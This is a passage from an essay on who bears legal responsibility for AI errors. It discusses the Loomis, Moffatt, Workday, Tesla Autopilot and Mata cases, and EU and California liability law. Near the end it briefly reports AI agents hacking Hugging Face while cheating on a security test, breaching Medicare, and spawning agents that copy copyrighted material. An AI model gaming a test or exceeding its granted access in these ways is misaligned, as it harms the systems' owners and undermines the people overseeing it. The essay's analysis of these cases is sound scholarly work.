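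Reviewing fewer cases more carefully may also do more good than approving them all. If the insurer's reviewer examined a random 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions, she would expect to see only four of the 200 harmful errors. That would directly protect very few customers, but she would have time to trace each error to its cause, and correcting one cause could prevent many more errors. She could still miss rare faults. If a fault caused only ten of the errors, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them appeared in her sample.

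A reviewer who has enough time, information and authority is responsible for the errors she could reasonably have caught. The company remains responsible for choosing the system, deciding how much she has to review, and acting on what she finds. If the carrier's recruiter ignored a warning that date formats were affecting scores, she would share the blame for rejecting Leila. If she had a minute to read the application and no sign that anything was wrong, she would not be to blame for the screener's error just because she signed off.

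## How courts and legislatures assign responsibility

A court could order the parcel carrier to pay Leila without deciding whether a screener can deserve blame, or whether the recruiter who signed her rejection deserves it. The court would only have to decide which person or company is legally responsible. In the cases so far, people have argued that a machine acted by itself, that nobody could see how it worked, or that somebody else made the real decision. These arguments have mostly failed, but none of the cases depended on an error as obscure as the date-format error.

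### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica checked. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The judge cited the score anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

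In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check his risk score because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. He also complained that the score described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed with the score, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that the result was wrong. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

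But the justices limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not treat the score as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community. Any report that includes the score must warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the score for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

Checking the answers is only a partial remedy. Leila could confirm that the screener had read her dates correctly and still not learn that it had marked her down for their format. The warnings are also hard to use, because a judge who knows that scores are too high for some defendants doesn't know whether this defendant's score is. The ruling makes the judge responsible for the sentence, whatever the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the majority but added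 that a judge who considers such a score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That helps if the judge has reasons of his own, but it is hard to tell from the record whether he had already formed his opinion before he saw the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stands.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated that they could not. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within a week, and spent months trying to get the difference back.

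In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

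The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he didn't say what reasonable care would have involved. He had little evidence to work with, since Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. In effect he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer, as most people would if a nurse misread a clear label. The inference is safer here than it would be for most learned systems, because anyone at the airline could have asked the chatbot about bereavement fares and compared its answer with the policy.

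The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada said it would comply.

### Whether a vendor acts for the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to manage applications, and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The tools he blamed included pymetrics, the games-based screening that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

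In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it only sells software. American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, and Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer has handed it the work of rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know about the screening, so they could not have discriminated on purpose, and if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

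This is the kind of responsibility gap philosophers describe, but Lin could close it by interpreting a statute. Her ruling treats Workday as the agent, so she did not need to decide whether its software was an agent in any philosophical sense. She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, which means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage regardless of intent.

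In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint go ahead, including claims under California law by people who live outside the state. The lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that this decision was not a ruling on whether anyone had suffered discrimination. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she also kept a claim that the software filters people out through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Leila's fourteen months of caring for her father would be such a gap, but her date format would count as a proxy only if writing dates in words were more common in a protected group. Otherwise, American law mostly leaves private employers free to reject people for arbitrary reasons.

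Workday now says that recruiters make the decisions. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group and not to let potentially millions of other applicants sue together (Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* covers both filings). It argues that each employer switches on and sets up the features for itself, so Lin would have to examine every job separately. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports another argument from the filings, that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is only weak evidence that the software was not the cause, because most employers reject or ignore most applicants anyway, and the software could still have made those outcomes more frequent. Lin will hear both motions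 on 9 March 2027.

### Two thirds the driver's fault

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing off the road. She died and he was badly injured.

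McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him and settled with the victims separately. Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that the design was defective and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible because the system enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending, according to the Washington Post's *Tesla ordered to pay $243 million in damages* (2025).

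The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, 2025). McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share under the verdict. The percentages determine who pays how much and don't measure moral blame.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the result as a warning to Tesla that blaming the driver may not work with juries. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, whereas a civil jury can find a distracted driver mostly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay for making distraction more likely.

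The verdict may not last. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the victims' side responded that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

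### Lawyers who cite invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six nonexistent court opinions. ChatGPT had made up the opinions and the quotations from them. When the judge questioned the opinions, the lawyers vouched for them. He found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them $5,000. Other judges have since sanctioned lawyers for similar filings, including a Colorado filing with nearly thirty defective citations.

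Lawyers in the early cases often said they had no idea that an AI could invent a case. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that this excuse should fail because fabrication is a foreseeable result of how language models work. They build a very small mathematical model of one part of a language model. It represents each kind of text as a list of numbers and keeps a weighted average of the lists for everything written so far. At each step it writes the kind of text that best matches that average, measured by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. Given a prompt based on *Mata*, it repeats two facts, produces six pieces of sound legal analysis and then switches to an invented precedent.

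Sound analysis has the numbers (0.8, 0, 0) and invented law has (0.9, 0.5, 0). As sound analysis accumulates, the average moves towards (0.8, 0, 0). At that average, sound analysis scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and invented law scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the output switches to invented law. But Restrepo and colleagues chose those numbers, and with them any long enough run of sound analysis would end in a fabrication. They acknowledge that the model is a deliberate simplification. It illustrates how a sudden switch could happen, but a lawyer can't use it to predict when a real system will switch.

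Even without the model, one can argue that such errors are foreseeable. By 2024 the American Bar Association had told lawyers that they must understand the limits of these tools, and anyone who read the legal news knew about *Mata*. A lawyer does not have to predict which citation will be false, just as the carrier did not have to predict the date format. Restrepo and colleagues usefully point out that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs sound may relax just before the invented case appears.

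Courts have not needed a new rule to deal with citations invented by machine-learning systems. Lawyers in American federal courts already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law they cite. This duty is fair because it is easy to perform. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and reveals a fabrication whatever caused it. Judges still consider what the lawyer knew. In *United States v. Cohen*, the judge imposed no sanctions for invented citations because nobody had proved bad faith.

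### California removes one defence

California's legislature addressed the separate-entity argument in AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026. When a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a narrower rule in Connecticut, where since October employers cannot use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

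AB 316 does not remove other defences. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts could not argue in a Californian court that the lifts had acted autonomously, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have predicted the failure. The statute therefore rules out a bad argument but does not settle the harder question of who should pay when an error really was unforeseeable.

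### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive it replaces was written for products like cars and kettles, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

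A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduced in a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

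Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a patient harmed by an opaque diagnostic system has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be difficult. The directive helps her in two ways. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court presumes them as long as she shows that they are likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

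Judging a product by what people are entitled to expect reintroduces human standards. A patient who knows nothing about neural networks expects a pneumonia detector to look at lungs, so a detector that relies on a metal token beside the patient clearly fails to meet that expectation. Non-human errors may therefore be easier to call defects than errors a human might make. If the detector misses a faint shadow that a good radiologist could also have missed, a court may decide that nobody was entitled to expect better.

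The manufacturer also has a defence that makes foreseeability relevant again. It escapes liability if, while the product was under its control, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may restrict this defence. The test is the general state of knowledge rather than what the company itself knew. Researchers described the hospital shortcut in 2018, so a company that sold a detector with the same fault today could hardly use this defence.

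None of this helps Leila, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or a lost job by itself. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have come closer to helping her. It would still have required fault, but it would have made claims easier to prove by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim the proposal would help. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) still draws on the proposal's definition of a duty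 of care, a standard of conduct that the law requires to prevent damage.

### Paying for an error nobody predicted

Under a fault rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the injured person has to say what it should have done. Industry custom doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court found the owners negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

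Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that decision, later turned the idea into a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the carrier $500 to reformat a hundred résumés and score them again, and doing so would have a one in ten chance of preventing $50,000 of harm to applicants. P × L is $5,000, so the carrier should run the check. An injured person can use the formula only if somebody has thought of the check, because otherwise there is no B to compare with P × L.

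Strict liability avoids the problem of deciding what the developer should have done, because the developer pays either way. It also gives the developer a reason to look for faults that no court knows about. For example, a diagnostic system might injure ten patients a year, at a cost of €100,000 each. If a well-known test would prevent four of these injuries for €250,000 a year, a developer that skipped it would be negligent. Once the developer runs the test, it owes nothing for the other six injuries under a fault rule. It could spend another €200,000 a year searching for unknown faults and expect to prevent three more injuries. It would lose money on that search under a fault rule, but under strict liability it would save €300,000 in compensation and come out €100,000 ahead.

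This is a good argument for strict liability where errors don't resemble human ones, because courts are worst at anticipating those errors. But it assumes that injured people sue and that the developer can afford to pay, and neither is certain. A very large accident could bankrupt the company. American law deals with this for nuclear power by capping operators' liability at the insurance available, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't reduce the possible damage.

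A strict rule also has to define what triggers payment. If the trigger is a defect, lawyers will argue about whether a safer design was available, which is in effect the same argument as the one about care. A rule that made a deployer pay for every harm its system caused would avoid this, but the injured person would still have to show that the system caused the harm. Leila doesn't know about the date format, so unless the carrier has to disclose how its screener scored her, a strict rule would help her no more than a fault rule.

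### Owners of dogs and wolves

AI agents make these problems worse, because one instruction can set off a long series of actions that nobody chose individually. Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, suggest borrowing from medieval English law on animals. As Harvard Magazine describes it, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them:

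| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian, such as the MyCity chatbot | Pit bull, such as a system that ranks emergency patients |
| No clear owner | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of developers have altered | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Under Weinstock's scheme, owners would pay for harm done by the machine-learning systems he likens to Pomeranians and pit bulls, and the pit bulls would be regulated more closely. People would mostly tolerate the foxes. Regulators would keep the wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock wants such systems to carry digital "dog tags" that identify the owner and what the system has permission to do. For harm by an agent that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests industry-funded insurance pools, or treating the agent as a legal person, as the law treats a company.

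The analogy to dog owners is useful because an owner can be liable for a bite even though nobody thinks the dog is a moral agent and the owner never wanted it to bite. The common law also often asked whether the owner already knew the dog was dangerous. New York would have had a weak defense under that test once journalists had published the errors of its MyCity chatbot.

But a dog's breed tells its owner roughly what to expect, while a language model's risk depends on its task and what it can access. The same model poses little danger when it answers questions about opening hours and much more when somebody gives it the company's bank password. Harvard Magazine also presents a July 2026 incident as a version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Those agents had a known owner, however, and truly ownerless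 agents are still mostly hypothetical. A rule that always names an owner in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars, would help prevent ownerless agents from becoming common.

### Reading human fault from a machine's conduct

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to make fault easier to prove. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sold a general tool, and nobody can sue the software.

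Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it pursued would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A diagram of who and what influenced each step would help the court divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The system itself would have no legal personality. They compare their proposal with Roman law, which made a master liable for a slave's business dealings, up to a limit that depended on what he had authorised.

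The evidence about safety features is the most useful of the three. If the records show that an agent opened a thousand accounts and no program stopped it, somebody failed to build a limit. Inferring what people intended or foresaw is riskier. For example, Mythos 5 answered that its attack would be harmful, but that doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic foresaw the attack. A court would learn almost nothing from the date format about the intentions of the carrier or its developer, since neither knew about it. The method is likely to work best on errors that look like something a person would have planned.

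### Both parties pay

The economist John Quiggin wants a blunter rule. In 2026 an AI agent breached the computer security of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the news caused a panic about rogue machines. On the blog Crooked Timber, Quiggin contrasts this reaction with the response to recent telephone failures that left Australians unable to reach the emergency services, when people blamed the telephone companies and nobody blamed their computers. He thinks that when something like the Medicare breach happens, either the person who typed the prompt or the company that made the agent must have made a mistake. If it is impossible to work out which, he thinks both should be liable for the full amount and divide the cost between them.

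Lawyers call this joint and several liability, and it protects the victim when one of the parties can't pay. In the Tesla case, the victims could claim only $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation from Tesla. If joint and several liability had applied, they could have claimed the full amount from Tesla, less whatever McGee had already paid them. Tesla would then have had to recover McGee's share from him.

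Quiggin's assumption that either the developer or the user must have made a mistake is doubtful, because both could be careful and still produce a harmful result between them. His rule could also be very hard on users. Someone who gives an agent his example prompt, "Australian medicine statistics", has done nothing reckless, but could owe millions if the developer went bankrupt. The rule would be fairer if it applied only between companies or capped a private user's share. It would, however, stop the developer and the deployer from avoiding liability by blaming each other. The carrier and its developer would each have a reason to ask where the training records came from.

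### Whether strict rules would deter useful systems

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeal court in the Tesla case that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang (2026), *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability does not tax innovation, because it rewards companies for making safer products (brief summarised in Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have money at stake. Quiggin partly accepts the business groups' objection. He expects liability to slow the development of agents drastically and to make companies give up some features, such as letting an agent log in with a user's passwords, but he thinks this would be good.

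The objection is strongest for machines that prevent more harm than they cause, because a company pays for the injuries its machines cause but receives nothing for those they prevent. In the invented region, human drivers injure 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would injure 180. If each injury costs $50,000 and drivers are at fault in 600 of the 1,000 cases, they and their insurers pay $30 million. Under a strict rule the company would pay for all 180 injuries, or $9 million, so it could easily afford to compete.

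A car with a smaller safety advantage that injured 900 people would cost its maker $45 million. That is more than human drivers pay, so the company might never launch it, even though it would prevent 100 injuries a year. The business groups have a point here. The plaintiffs' lawyers could reply that the company should make the car safer first, but the extra injuries would continue while it tried. The problem comes from judging the car by a strict rule and the drivers it replaces by a fault rule. If human drivers also had to pay for every injury they caused, they would owe $50 million, and the safer car would again be cheaper. A legislature that doesn't want to change the law for human drivers could instead pay part of the compensation from public funds while a new system is still improving, but this would weaken the company's reason to improve it.
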